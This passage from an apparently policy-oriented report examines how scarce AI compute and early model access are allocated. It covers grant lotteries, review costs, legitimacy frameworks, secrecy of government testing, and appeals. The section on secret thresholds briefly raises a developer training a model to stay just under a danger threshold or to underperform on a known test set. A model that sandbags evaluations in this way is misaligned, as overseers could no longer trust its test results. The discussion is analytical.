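| Fund the best 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Fund 15%, drawn by lot from the best 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Fund the best 15%, with prestige worth 0.25 to each winner | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.04 |

Stricter selection picks better projects, but the waste grows faster than the value. In the lottery, a researcher who qualifies has only a one-in-three chance of an award, so it makes sense to put in only a third of the effort. Prestige makes people work harder on proposals without changing who wins, and here it turns the programme into a net loss. An allocator could have the same problem if it lets a place on its list become prestigious.

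Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers to illustrate the model and did not fit them to data. They also point out that imperfect reviewing reduces waste, because polishing an excellent proposal gains little if reviewers can't tell it from a very good one. The 13% that Pollitt and colleagues measured is far below the waste in the table, but the two are not quite comparable because the 13% counts salaries and the table counts lost research.

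Two cases also support the model's prediction that effort depends on the prize and not on the application form. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application, and researchers spent more time on it than before. Two divisions of the National Science Foundation introduced a short first stage in 2012, found that it barely reduced applicants' total workload, and later dropped it. Gross and Bergstrom call both cases anecdotes.

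### A cheaper first stage

Suppose 400 researchers apply for 100 awards of computing time. Each researcher spends 40 hours on the application, and three reviewers each spend 3 hours reading it. Applicants spend 400 × 40 = 16,000 hours and reviewers spend 400 × 3 × 3 = 3,600 hours. The total is 19,600 hours, or 196 per award.

Now suppose every applicant first writes a 4-hour outline, which one reviewer reads for half an hour. The best 150 applicants then write full applications, which get the usual three reviews. Applicants spend 1,600 hours on outlines and 6,000 on full applications, while reviewers spend 200 and 1,350. The total is 9,150 hours, or 91.5 per award.

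| Procedure | Applicants' hours | Reviewers' hours | Hours per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full applications from all 400 | 16,000 | 3,600 | 196 |
| Outlines, one short reading, 150 full applications | 7,600 | 1,550 | 91.5 |
| Outlines, lottery for 150 places, full applications | 7,600 | 1,350 | 89.5 |
| Full applications from all 400, lottery among the good ones | 16,000 | 3,600 | 196 |

Replacing the short reading with a lottery saves only two more hours per award. Nearly all the time saved comes from asking fewer people for a full application. A lottery at the end saves no time unless applicants respond to the worse odds by putting less work into their applications, as the contest model predicts.

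The example assumes that applicants spend only four hours on an outline. In a German programme that asked for only 1,500 characters, applicants and their collaborators reported spending 10.7 hours between them. At that rate the two-stage procedure would take about 118 hours per award, still much less than 196.

Chatbots also change the calculation, because they make applications faster to write but not faster to review. If a full application took 10 hours instead of 40 and four times as many people applied, applicants would still spend 16,000 hours in total, but reviewers would need 14,400, and the single-stage procedure would take 304 hours per award. FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* quotes a US transport official as saying that a call to industry that used to draw perhaps 10 responses now draws 500.

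Research funders are under similar pressure. The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications in the latest round of its early-career grants, 60% more than a year before, and can fund about one in 20, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. A former panel member blames AI-written proposals, but the ERC had also widened eligibility, so AI's share of the rise is unclear. Some ERC panels now face more than 250 proposals instead of 50 to 150, according to Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*. The ERC planned to make more rejected applicants wait longer before reapplying, but mostly dropped the plan after more than 1,000 scientists objected.

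UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, is trying several remedies. Since October 2026, these have included letting staff reject weak applications before expert review and having applicants review each other. UKRI aims to cut processing times by at least half by 2031.

### How much accuracy is there to lose?

A half-hour reading will drop some projects that full review would have chosen. In the example, the procedure saves 10,450 hours. If it drops 20 of the best 100 projects, it saves about 520 hours, or 13 weeks of a researcher's work, for each project lost. That is worthwhile unless the lost project is better than its replacement by more than those 13 weeks of work.

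Full review also produces many errors. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

The ALMA radio telescope in Chile, where demand exceeds supply by more than seven to one, has tried two ways of reviewing proposals. Until 2019, panels of experts read proposals and met to discuss the better ones. Now each team that applies must supply a reviewer, who works alone to rank ten other proposals. If the reviewer doesn't finish, the team's own proposal is disqualified. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) reports that 158 panellists wrote 10,702 reviews in 2019, while 1,106 reviewers wrote 15,931 in 2025. The new system eliminated travel and the enormous individual workloads, but it needs about 50%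 more reviews for slightly fewer proposals, so it shifted the burden to applicants more than it reduced it.

The two systems favour much the same kinds of proposals, and reviewers disagree widely in both. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) measures how far reviewers differed when ranking the same proposal from 1 to 10. The spread (standard deviation) of their ranks was 2.6 under the new system and 2.4 among panellists before they met. Random ranking would give 2.9, and perfect judgement 1.1. Discussion reduced the panellists' spread to 2.0, mainly because they agreed more on the best and worst proposals.

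An average of ten rankings is more reliable than any one of them, and disagreement among reviewers doesn't prove that they are wrong. But an allocator could probably spend less on separating middling proposals without losing much accuracy. It should be more careful with the strongest proposals, where discussion helps reviewers agree.

### What lottery trials have saved

A partial lottery combines chance with some check on quality, and how much work it saves depends on which comes first. Germany's Freiraum programme, which funds new ideas in university teaching, holds the lottery first. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) followed its 2024 round in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. Applicants sent in 6,033 short outlines, and the foundation drew 500 of the 5,792 eligible ones. Of the applicants drawn, 461 wrote full proposals, which took them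 and their collaborators about 72 hours each, and 152 won funding.

Luebber and colleagues put the cost of the round at €4.19 million, or 8.4% of the €50 million available. They estimate that a conventional competition would have cost €13.13 million, so the lottery saved 68%. The first figure is based on hours reported in surveys. The second comes from a simulation that relies on applicants' own guesses about whether they would have written a full proposal without the lottery. Some who expected to write one would surely have decided against it, so the real saving may be smaller.

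The lottery eliminated more than nine in ten eligible outlines before anyone judged their merit. Reviewers said the surviving proposals were about as good as they expected, but Luebber and colleagues were not allowed to assess the proposals themselves. Such a draw may be acceptable for awarding chip-hours that applicants can seek again next year, but using one to allocate early access to a model that can attack power grids would leave out most of the operators who need it.

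The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a lottery for small humanities and social science grants. Assessors check whether each application is good enough, and the roughly 60% that pass enter the draw. The academy wanted to reduce assessors' workload. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the grants, says the trial has done so, but the announcement gives no figure for the hours saved. Applicant numbers have also risen by about 70%, which must have used up some of the saving. Pollitt and colleagues doubt that lotteries used only to settle borderline cases, as in Switzerland, reduce the work at all, since everyone still writes a full application.

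Funders can also save time without a lottery. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian health scheme in which applicants spent about seven days on a proposal and received a decision within six to eight weeks. *Can't We Do Better?* cites an average of 38 days to prepare a new proposal for Australia's main medical funder. The scheme's budgets were typically only AU$60,000 to AU$75,000, so the smaller awards may explain part of the difference.

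### The authorization gap

An award can go to waste if the recipient lacks permission to use it for the intended research. Lavinda, the chemist who surveyed academic access to AI, uses the term "authorization gap" for the distance between receiving an award and having that permission. The developer controls the account, but the university decides what its staff may do with it, and neither sees the whole process.

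The survey started with 15 access pathways, using their public pages as of 19 September 2026. To qualify, a pathway had to offer advanced models or AI computing, name academic or non-profit researchers, publish its terms, and be open or due to reopen. Ten qualified, three had passed their deadlines, and two offered general cloud credits without mentioning AI. Two coding passes, both made with the help of AI models, then classified the ten by the same rules, each without access to the other's results.

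| Finding | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| States who is eligible | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Does not state how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| Reports no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
| Does not state who is liable | 5 | 7 |
| No clear path from award to use without the institution | 8 | 9 |

Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements for institutions, but found only three in total on each pass. The pathways are fairly clear about who can get in, but much less clear about what happens next.

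Some of these results are firmer than others. Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond chance, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. It was 1 for duration but only 0.36 for liability and 0.28 for the path from award to use. Both coding passes relied on AI models, so they could share a mistake. The last row of the table also includes unclear cases, so it doesn't show that eight or nine programmes run into an obstacle in practice.

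The second part of the study covers one award at an American university, where Lavinda was the lead researcher. A developer had granted a workspace with 25 seats. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether a supervised team could use the workspace with public or unrestricted information, and what approval it would need. The system issued an automatic ticket, but eighteen days later there had been no decision, request for documents or other substantive answer.

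If such an award lasts a year, 18 days is about 5% of it, and the developer would still count all 25 seats as delivered. The wait hadn't ended when the observation did, so 18 days is a minimum. The start date comes from Lavinda's own account, and it is unclear whether anyone was working on the request. The case shows that a researcher can follow the published rules and still be left waiting, but a single case can't show how common such waits are or how long they usually last.

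Measuring the gap would take little effort. Lavinda suggests that programmes record how many awards lead to real use, how long that takes, whether the institution has given clearance, and whether the project is still running after, say, 90 days. Universities could name the person who decides and say how long an answer should take.

### How long should a government review last?

Delaying a model's release harms people who could have used it safely, but protects people an early release would have harmed. Both effects matter in the dispute over whether the US government should have 14, 30 or 90 days with a new model. Executive Order 14409 gives it up to 30 days, before the model goes to trusted partners.

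A longer window gives testers a better chance of finding a serious fault. Some jailbreaks take weeks to discover, and officials who have to finish in 14 days may check only for the dangers they already know. But officials ran their further tests of GPT-5.6 within its 13-day preview, and a longer window can overlap with the next release. Google launched restricted versions of two successive Gemini models four weeks apart in the autumn, so with a 90-day window, officials would still have been testing the first when the second arrived.

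The review window also shortens defenders' head start, because trusted partners can't start looking for flaws until the review ends. The head start lasts only the six or seven months that open-weight models need to catch up, so a 14-day review takes up about 7% of it, a 30-day review 15% and a 90-day review 45%. In the earlier hypothetical example, where maintainers repaired 10 flaws a week, these reviews would postpone about 20, 43 and 129 repairs.

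Ideally the review would stop when another day of testing is likely to prevent less harm than another day of waiting causes. Both harms are hard to measure, because the attacks a review prevents never happen, and customers who wait lose only the new model's improvement over the old one. Strong claims about the harm from a long review or the danger of a short one are therefore mostly assertion. Thirty days looks reasonable as a maximum, provided that officials clear a model for release as soon as their tests are done. If the tests take 13 days, the model can come out 17 days sooner than under a fixed 30-day wait.

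### When access disappears overnight

Losing a model is worse than waiting for a new one when people have already built their work around the model they lose. Suppose a firm earns $10,000 a day from a service that runs on one model and would need five days to move it to another. If the model is withdrawn without notice, the firm loses $50,000 of income. Three days' notice would cut the loss to $20,000, and five days' notice would avoid it, though the firm would still have to pay for the move.

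Anthropic's customers had no such notice when Fable and Mythos went offline in June. The length of the shutdown is on record, but the damage is much less certain. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, had an incentive to describe its losses as serious. Multiplying Anthropic's daily sales by the length of the shutdown wouldn't measure customers' losses either, because some could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor with slightly worse results, while others may have lost far more than they had been paying for the model.

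A good estimate would compare the output of similar firms that relied on Fable to different degrees, before, during and after the shutdown. It would also have to include the cost of precautions. A firm that now keeps a second supplier ready pays for it every month, even if the government never orders another shutdown.

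## Legitimacy: when those refused have reason to accept the decision

Someone who loses access to a model may complain about losing something useful, and may also argue that no one had the right to take it away. Legion LegalTech made the second complaint when it asked a court to overturn the order against Fable.

Legitimacy is the quality of a decision-maker or procedure that gives people, including those it turns away, reason to accept its decisions. People can accept a decision without agreeing with it. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a fair trial, whose "not guilty" verdict we can accept as legitimate even if we think the jury got it wrong. Similarly, a laboratory might think a review panel misjudged its proposal but still accept that the decision was the panel's to make.

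### A moral standard and a fact about opinion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes descriptive from normative legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which the sociologist Max Weber used, a regime is legitimate if people believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its laws. A survey can measure this belief. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate if it is morally justified, whatever people believe.

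An allocator can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A committee that secretly favours its friends may be widely trusted until somebody finds out, while an honest committee that has to reject 19 out of 20 applicants may be very unpopular.

Philosophers also disagree about what normative legitimacy justifies. John Rawls thought it justifies the use of force. On that view, the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic needed legitimacy far more than Project Glasswing did, because Anthropic risked prosecution if it disobeyed, while the firms left out of Glasswing only failed to get a product. Joseph Raz thought legitimacy justifies authority, and that people should normally defer to an authority if following it helps them act on their own reasons better than they would by judging for themselves. A hospital can't test Fable's safeguards, so by Raz's standard it has good reason to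 defer to government testers who can. It has much less reason to defer to those testers about which hospitals should get a model first, unless they also know a lot about hospitals.

Legitimacy also differs from justice. Rawls held that an institution could be legitimate and still somewhat unjust. Philip Pettit adds that a state could impose a just social order in an improper way. The department's order would be an example of Pettit's case if Fable really was too dangerous in June but the department skipped a step that the law required.

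### Participation, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who studied the European Union, distinguished between input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation, and output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added throughput, which covers what happens between the two: how well the process works, how open it is and whether anyone has to answer for it.

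Glasswing did best on output legitimacy, at least for companies that could fix their own code. Its input legitimacy was poor because the organisations and countries it left out had no say in the criteria. An honest lottery for computing time has excellent throughput legitimacy, but its input legitimacy is no better than Glasswing's if nobody asked researchers whether they wanted a lottery.

Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the decision process, is indispensable but can't replace input and output legitimacy. This seems right for access to AI, because a company could answer every application politely within two days and still apply a rule that leaves hospitals undefended.

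One way to improve input is to ask the public. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (Hutton Ferris and Kniess, 2026) examines groups of randomly chosen citizens who study a question and make recommendations, and finds the case for them weaker than their popularity suggests. One type, with 10 to 25 members, costs £30,000 to £100,000. Outsiders can also make odd choices, as when citizens consulted in Oregon in the late 1980s ranked vasectomies above hip replacements for public funding. Hutton Ferris and Kniess expect officials to learn more, on many questions, from the people a policy affects than from a random sample. For early access to a security model, that would mean asking hospital technicians and volunteer maintainers, who know what they could repair.

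### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed the best-known test of whether health care rationing is legitimate. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) argued that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on the principles for setting priorities. For example, doctors who never agree on how much extra priority the sickest patients deserve might still agree on a process for deciding it.

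*Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels and Sabin, 2008) sets four conditions. Suppose an allocator refuses a regional water company early access to a model that finds security flaws.

- Publicity: the allocator makes its decisions and the reasons for them public. The company can find out that it lost its place because it had no staff to repair flaws.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, even if they would weigh them differently. Repair staff are relevant. A donation to the minister's party isn't.
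- Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the allocator can change it when new evidence or arguments appear. The company can show that it has since hired two engineers.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the allocator keeps to the other three conditions.

The company may still think water should come before banking. But it can see that the allocator judged its case on sensible grounds, and it knows what would change the decision.

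The conditions don't require public participation, and Daniels and Sabin allow their form to vary by institution. A programme that hands out small computing awards could meet the first condition with a web page and a two-line explanation. That would be far too little for a decision about who gets access to defend a power grid.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for the public health service, has used the framework. An allocator can also win support while only partly meeting the framework's conditions, as a committee that advises on Israel's publicly funded treatments has done. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* compares the committee in 1999, 2010 and 2019 with those conditions. No regulation required the committee to publish its decisions or reasons in any of those years, but public discussion showed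 stable support for it, mostly because people saw it as professional, objective and transparent. That is good evidence of descriptive legitimacy, but this support depends on the committee staying open when it doesn't have to.

### When a fair procedure gives an unfair share

A procedure can satisfy all four conditions and still divide compute badly. In the earlier example with 100 units of compute, a panel could publish relevant reasons for giving the three applicants 10, 30 and 60 units, or for giving them 0, 30 and 70. The four conditions don't determine which division is fairer.

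Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, thinks the relevance condition is the weak point because almost any reason can satisfy it. NICE has added several considerations to its calculations of cost-effectiveness, including the severity of a disease, innovation, the end of life, disadvantaged groups and children. All are relevant, but NICE has no explicit rule for trading them off. Decision-makers therefore rely on intuition, which Badano warns can conceal habit and vested interests. An official who wanted to favour a large bank over a group of rural clinics could cite "critical infrastructure", which is a relevant reason.

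Publishing the weight given to each criterion would help. If repair capacity counted for 40% of an applicant's score and potential harm for 60%, a rejected applicant could check the sum. Whoever chose those weights would still have to defend them, but would have to do so publicly.

The philosopher Dan Hausman makes a broader objection, which Voorhoeve, Dale and Gopinathan try to answer in *Response to critics of Open and Inclusive*. Hausman holds that giving people fair shares matters most. In his view, a fair procedure is valuable only if it leads to fair shares, or if principles of fairness leave several options open. If he is right, an allocator that already knows the fair answer should carry it out.

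Voorhoeve and colleagues reply that people who bear the cost of a decision may not know why it is fair, and deserve some assurance that it doesn't just serve a favoured group. They may also hold different values from the experts. In 2017 Ukraine passed a law to fund a basic package of health care from taxes, which many experts considered fairer than insurance tied to people's pay. The reformers were in a hurry and didn't consult the medical associations. Yuriy Dzhygyr, one of their leading advisers, now says that forcing the decision through produced much more resentment. In Thailand, officials used an open process to decide whether to fund drugs that prevent HIV, even though their criteria clearly favoured funding. People surveyed thought the process had helped public trust.

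Two cases can't show how much of the difference was due to procedure, and Voorhoeve and colleagues are defending a report that they helped write. Their moral point doesn't depend on the cases, though, because people can be owed an explanation even if it won't change their minds.

Hausman is still right that explanation can't justify a bad division. Daniels and Sabin accept a limit of this kind, since they say that decisions must also satisfy general demands of justice, such as not discriminating. Rid, in *Justice and procedure*, suggests calling this "constrained pure procedural justice". The result of a fair procedure counts as fair, much like the result of an honest draw, but only if it meets those demands. This suits compute well, because there are many defensible ways to divide chip-hours between a cancer study and a climate model, but excluding applicants because of their religion is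 indefensible.

### Do people accept a refusal more readily if the procedure was fair?

People who think an authority acts fairly tend to support it. *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2024) combined 118 results from 37 publications covering 50,814 people. The average correlation between rating an authority's procedures as fair and holding favourable views of the authority or its decisions was 0.43. If both ratings follow a normal distribution, about 64% of people who rate the procedures above the median would also be above the median in support, compared with 50% if there were no connection. The correlation was 0.51 for attitudes to institutions or the whole political system, but 0.40 for attitudes to particular rules, plans and decisions.

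These figures are weaker evidence about refusals than they seem. Many come from surveys that asked the same people for both opinions, and a rejected applicant may call a procedure unfair because of the rejection. Gulevich and colleagues found signs of publication bias and very large differences between studies. They also excluded private companies, so we can infer little from the average about how people react to a refusal from Anthropic. One result is unusable because the text contradicts the main table on whether support is more closely tied to general ratings of fairness or to ratings on a list of specific norms.

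The correlation was about as strong in authoritarian and partly authoritarian countries (0.48) as in democracies (0.41). A government can evidently gain support by appearing fair even if it has no moral right to rule, which is a good reason not to treat popularity as proof of normative legitimacy.

Experiments can separate the effect of a procedure from the effect of its result, because the researcher controls both. Researchers in Sweden ran 27 of them. In 18, participants read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, to go either to Doctors Without Borders or towards a class celebration. The researchers varied which side won and either who made the decision or how it was made. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

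Getting the preferred result raised acceptance about twice as much as a better procedure did. In 25 of the 27 experiments, winners also rated the procedure as fairer than losers did. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,001 adults and a proposed local ban on begging, whether a referendum or the local council decided made no clear difference to acceptance. In two survey experiments with the general population, *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also found that people accepted a decision much more readily when it went their way.

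The Swedish experiments were about policies that apply to everyone, whereas an application for compute concerns one applicant. Most older research deals with individual decisions, and a review of 45 such studies found that people react more strongly to the fairness of a procedure when the result goes against them. A fair procedure may therefore matter most to the applicants an allocator turns away.

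What happens after the decision may matter too. In *Det är inte över förrän det är över* (Swedish for "It's not over until it's over"), de Fine Licht et al. (2023) draw on survey experiments that tested how politicians announced and explained a school closure, whether residents could respond afterwards, and whether the politicians did anything to soften the effects. De Fine Licht et al. think politicians may be missing an opportunity at this stage, but warn that reading a fictional story is not the same as living through a real closure. An allocator could similarly soften a refusal by offering a rejected hospital a scan of its code by someone else who has the model.

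None of these experiments involved access to compute or AI models. Fair procedure probably has only a modest effect on whether someone accepts any single refusal, so an allocator cannot safely promise that good explanations will satisfy everyone. Fair treatment may have a larger effect on long-term trust in the allocator, which matters to a programme whose rejected applicants will apply again next year.

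### Three regimes compared

The table applies the four conditions to the research computing programme ACCESS, the original Glasswing scheme and the US government's selection of trusted partners.

| Condition | ACCESS | Project Glasswing | US trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Limits, procedures and common grounds for refusal are public | General criterion and launch partners public; no reasons for those left out | Broad purposes public; selection criteria and full list of names not public |
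| Relevant reasons | Need, suitability and sound methods; priority for NSF grants is debatable | Harm that an attack would cause; weight of commercial interests unknown | Unknown |
| Appeal and revision | Researchers can submit a new request; separate appeal unknown | No known appeal; Anthropic widened the list in June | No known appeal |
| Enforcement | NSF oversees the award that funds the programme; checks on single decisions unknown | No known outside enforcement | Unknown; Executive Order 14409 gives applicants no right to sue under it |

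An unknown in the publicity row means the allocator has failed that condition, because publicity depends on what outsiders can find out about the criteria. An unknown under enforcement is less conclusive, because officials may have an unannounced internal review.

ACCESS comes out best. Its rules favour researchers who already have grants, but a researcher can read those rules, object to them and plan around them. Glasswing comes second, and Anthropic has improved on it since October by publishing the evidence that it accepts from security firms. The government's scheme comes last, judging by the public record, although it is the only one of the three backed by state power.

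*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, traces part of the problem to the label "trusted partner", which sounds like a technical grade but doesn't specify what a partner may do with a model, for how long, or under what security rules. Without those details, a rejected applicant can't tell whether it failed a test or lacked connections.

### May a company choose who can defend themselves?

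Critics of Glasswing object to more than its criteria. They argue that a private company has no standing to make such a choice at all:

1. Early access to a model like Mythos can determine whether an organisation is able to protect itself from attack.
2. Whoever chooses the early users is therefore distributing protection, which is a public matter.
3. Decisions on public matters should come from someone who answers to the people affected.
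4. A company answers mainly to its owners and customers, and to the law.
5. So a company has no standing to choose.

The first premise is true only for a while and only for some organisations. Others catch up within months, and many firms could improve their security more by installing old patches than by obtaining a new model.

The second premise is harder to assess. Companies can normally refuse customers without a public mandate, but those customers can usually go elsewhere, and the company rarely created the danger they want protection from. When Anthropic announced Mythos, nobody else offered a model like it, and the same model could both create the danger and protect against it. That makes Anthropic's choice of who gets access look much more like a public decision.

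Any serious criterion also raises political questions that security engineers have no special ability to settle. A company that chooses to help democracies defend themselves first must decide which countries are democracies, what to do about an ally that is sliding into autocracy, and which side to supply when two groups both claim to be the government. People may also disagree about who counts as a "credible defender". An American company may think first of the firms its American customers rely on, while a citizen of a smaller country may think of that country's own cyber agency.

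The best reply is that someone has to decide before suitable institutions exist. Once Anthropic had built Mythos, releasing it to everyone, to no one or to 50 organisations would each have been Anthropic's decision. Objecting that the company had no standing would not have helped it choose. In April the American government had no framework for these releases, and waiting for one would have left the flaws in place.

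This reply justifies only limited, temporary authority. A passer-by may direct traffic after a crash because the police haven't arrived, but may not charge a toll, wave friends through or carry on after the police take over. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could hold Mythos back and choose some early users in an emergency, but it should also have explained its choices, avoided favouring its own business and looked for someone better placed to take over. The Stimson Center worries that less well-meaning companies could later use the same argument to control who gets access to AI.

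Transferring the decision from a company to government officials gives the public more say only if people can see enough to hold those officials responsible. Voters can remove an American president but not Anthropic's chief executive, yet the trusted-partner scheme discloses less than Glasswing does. In *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, Combs quotes John Coleman of the free-speech organisation FIRE calling the administration's recent moves a "power grab".

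The argument against private choice therefore fails as a criticism of Anthropic's actions in April, at least for the first few weeks. It has become stronger since, because Anthropic has turned an emergency measure into lasting tiers and has had time to arrange outside review. The company should now have much less say over which kinds of organisation, and which countries, get access first.

### How much has to stay secret?

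The case for keeping the White House's testing framework unpublished, as officials planned to do in August according to Semafor, has four steps:

1. Adversaries or developers could exploit the details of the tests and thresholds.
2. The resulting harm could be serious.
3. Secrecy makes this harder.
4. Keeping only part of the framework secret would not be enough.

The first three steps are reasonable. If the government treated a model as dangerous once it could turn half of a set of known flaws into working attacks, a developer who knew this could train a model to succeed 49% of the time, or to do badly on that particular set. The tests might also reveal which systems American agencies are worried about or know how to break into. According to Semafor's column, an early look at a model may also help the government with its own cyber operations, which it would want to keep private anyway.

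Keeping a threshold secret protects against gaming less than it seems to, because the developers most able to game it are those whose models the government tests. They can learn a good deal about the threshold from a series of test results without being told what it is.

The case fails at the fourth step. A water company needs to know where to apply, what security it must have, who decides, how long they take and why they said no. None of this information would help anyone build a more dangerous model, and the company doesn't need to see the test questions. Officials could publish a quarterly notice like this invented one: 180 organisations applied, and officials admitted 60, refused 90 and had not yet decided on 30. Of the refusals, 70 were for weak security and 20 were because the applicant had no staff to repair flaws. Half of the decisions took less than 12 days.

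Applicants can game published criteria too. If officials require a business to be at least a year old, someone will buy an old shell company. But Anthropic publishes such a rule and combines it with references and monitoring, so it evidently thinks the risk is manageable. Names are more sensitive than totals, because thieves could use a list of partners to choose which accounts to steal. Officials could withhold the names of small utilities and still publish how many partners they admitted from each sector and country.

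Semafor's column compares the framework with drug approval and car safety, where the public would not accept secret methods. The comparison is only partly fair, because a developer can train a model for a known test, while a car does not adapt to a crash test in this way. Semafor also suggests that officials may have little to hide, because the science of testing these models is immature. If so, that is a reason to publish more, since an unfinished method benefits from outside criticism and applicants ought to know how uncertain the judgements are.

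RUSI points out that the EU's AI Act already sets out in public law when the AI Office may demand information from a developer, evaluate a model and bring in independent experts. Officials can keep a particular test confidential while their powers remain public. RUSI proposes that governments start with a few basic disclosures, including what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must do to qualify, and work out formal standards later. These disclosures would answer most of the complaints about secrecy without revealing any tests.

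### The countries left out

Foreign organisations are worse off than American ones under any of these arrangements. A flaw in widely used software endangers a clinic in Nairobi as much as a clinic in Ohio, but the Nairobi clinic's staff can't vote in American elections and have no member of Congress to write to. Daniels's framework doesn't fully solve this problem because it was designed for health systems that serve a defined population. It doesn't settle who belongs to that population when the danger crosses borders.

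An American official could reasonably reply that a government's first duty is to its own citizens, and that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. These are decent reasons to let American agencies and utilities get access first, but much weaker reasons to take a model away overnight from paying customers in friendly countries, as happened in June.

Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing included foreign organisations, so RUSI overstates the limits on access when it writes that the new controls leave out every country except the United States. Its claim is closer to the truth about who has a say in decisions. RUSI reports that European leaders did not discuss the order when they met Amodei and Trump at a G7 summit during the Fable suspension.

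Some governments and companies are responding by building their own systems. The European Commission has proposed measures for technological independence, and a group of companies that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK plans what it calls Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. Latin America has Latam-GPT, and South-East Asia has SEA-LION. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open model family. RUSI doubts that these efforts will bring full independence. The Stimson Center expects that countries worried about being cut off will probably turn to Chinese AI, which would leave American officials with less influence over how those countries use it.

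Washington could give foreign users more reason to accept its decisions without giving them a veto. It could publish criteria that foreign hospitals and utilities can also meet, warn allies before it suspends a service, and let their safety institutes examine some of the evidence. RUSI wants countries to design their rules to work together, so that one government can reuse another's checks.

Companies can also promise to resist orders to cut off customers. Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there. Such a promise gives foreign customers someone to argue for them in an American court, though the service might still be suspended while the judges decided the case.

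## Review: how decisions are checked, changed and ended

Going to court is a slow and expensive way to correct a decision about compute or model access, so most regimes need something quicker. An appeal reviews whether the allocator decided a single case correctly, an audit checks how the allocator or a recipient has behaved, and an evaluation tests whether the rule itself works. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless it is renewed, which forces a decision about whether the regime should exist.

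Daniels and Sabin include appeal among their four conditions for a legitimate process, but an appeal can't fix a bad rule. An applicant who fails a pointless test will also lose the appeal if the allocator marked the test correctly. Audits have a similar limit, because auditors may find that everyone complied with a rule that helps no one.

Some supercomputer centres take back part of a project's award of computing time if the project has barely used it. Suppose a team has 120,000 node-hours for a year, and the centre may reclaim half the unused hours of any project that has used less than 25% of its award after six months. If the team has used 12,000 hours (10%) by then, the centre can take back 54,000 of the remaining 108,000 and offer them to others.

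| Review | Who can start it | Records it needs | Who decides | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The team that lost hours | Job logs, machine faults, the team's timetable | Someone who did not make the first decision | The centre returns some or all of the hours |
| Audit | The centre, its funder or anyone who reports misuse | What ran, when, and for whom | An auditor reports, and the centre or funder acts | Tighter controls or a closed account |
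| Evaluation | The funder or a users' committee | Use of the machine before and after the rule, and what became of reclaimed hours | The funder | A different threshold, or no rule |
| Sunset clause | Nobody; the date arrives | A recent evaluation | Whoever can renew the rule | Renewal, amendment or an end |

The team should win its appeal if the machine was out of order for most of the six months. An audit might find that another team passed the 25% mark by running meaningless jobs. An evaluation might show that most of the reclaimed hours reached new users too late in the year to be useful, but only if the centre had tracked those hours from the start.

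### Appeals and end dates in government

American export regulations allow applicants to appeal formally when they are refused a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security must first tell an applicant why it intends to refuse, as far as national security allows, and give the applicant 20 days to respond. After a refusal, the applicant has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who heads the bureau, and that official's decision is final. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the bureau from the ordinary law under which courts review agencies' decisions.

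An exporter therefore gets reasons and a deadline, which is more than applicants for trusted-partner status are known to get. But the person who hears the appeal runs the agency that refused the licence. An appeal would have been even less useful to Anthropic in June 2026, because it would have gone to a subordinate of the Commerce Secretary, who had sent the letter about Fable himself.

The bureau can also audit exporters, who must keep their records for five years. Ending a rule has been less orderly. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after officials announced they would not enforce it.

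A sunset clause would have set a date for that decision, but such clauses can also end useful rules by accident. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that the main legal protections for companies that share details of software flaws with the government ran only to 30 September 2026. Congress had let the same protections lapse for about six weeks during a government shutdown in autumn 2025, without any finding that the protections did harm. A better clause would require an evaluation a few months before the expiry date and specify what happens if nobody acts.

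### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over four years. This internal allocation rule divided scarce chips between safety research and the company's other work.

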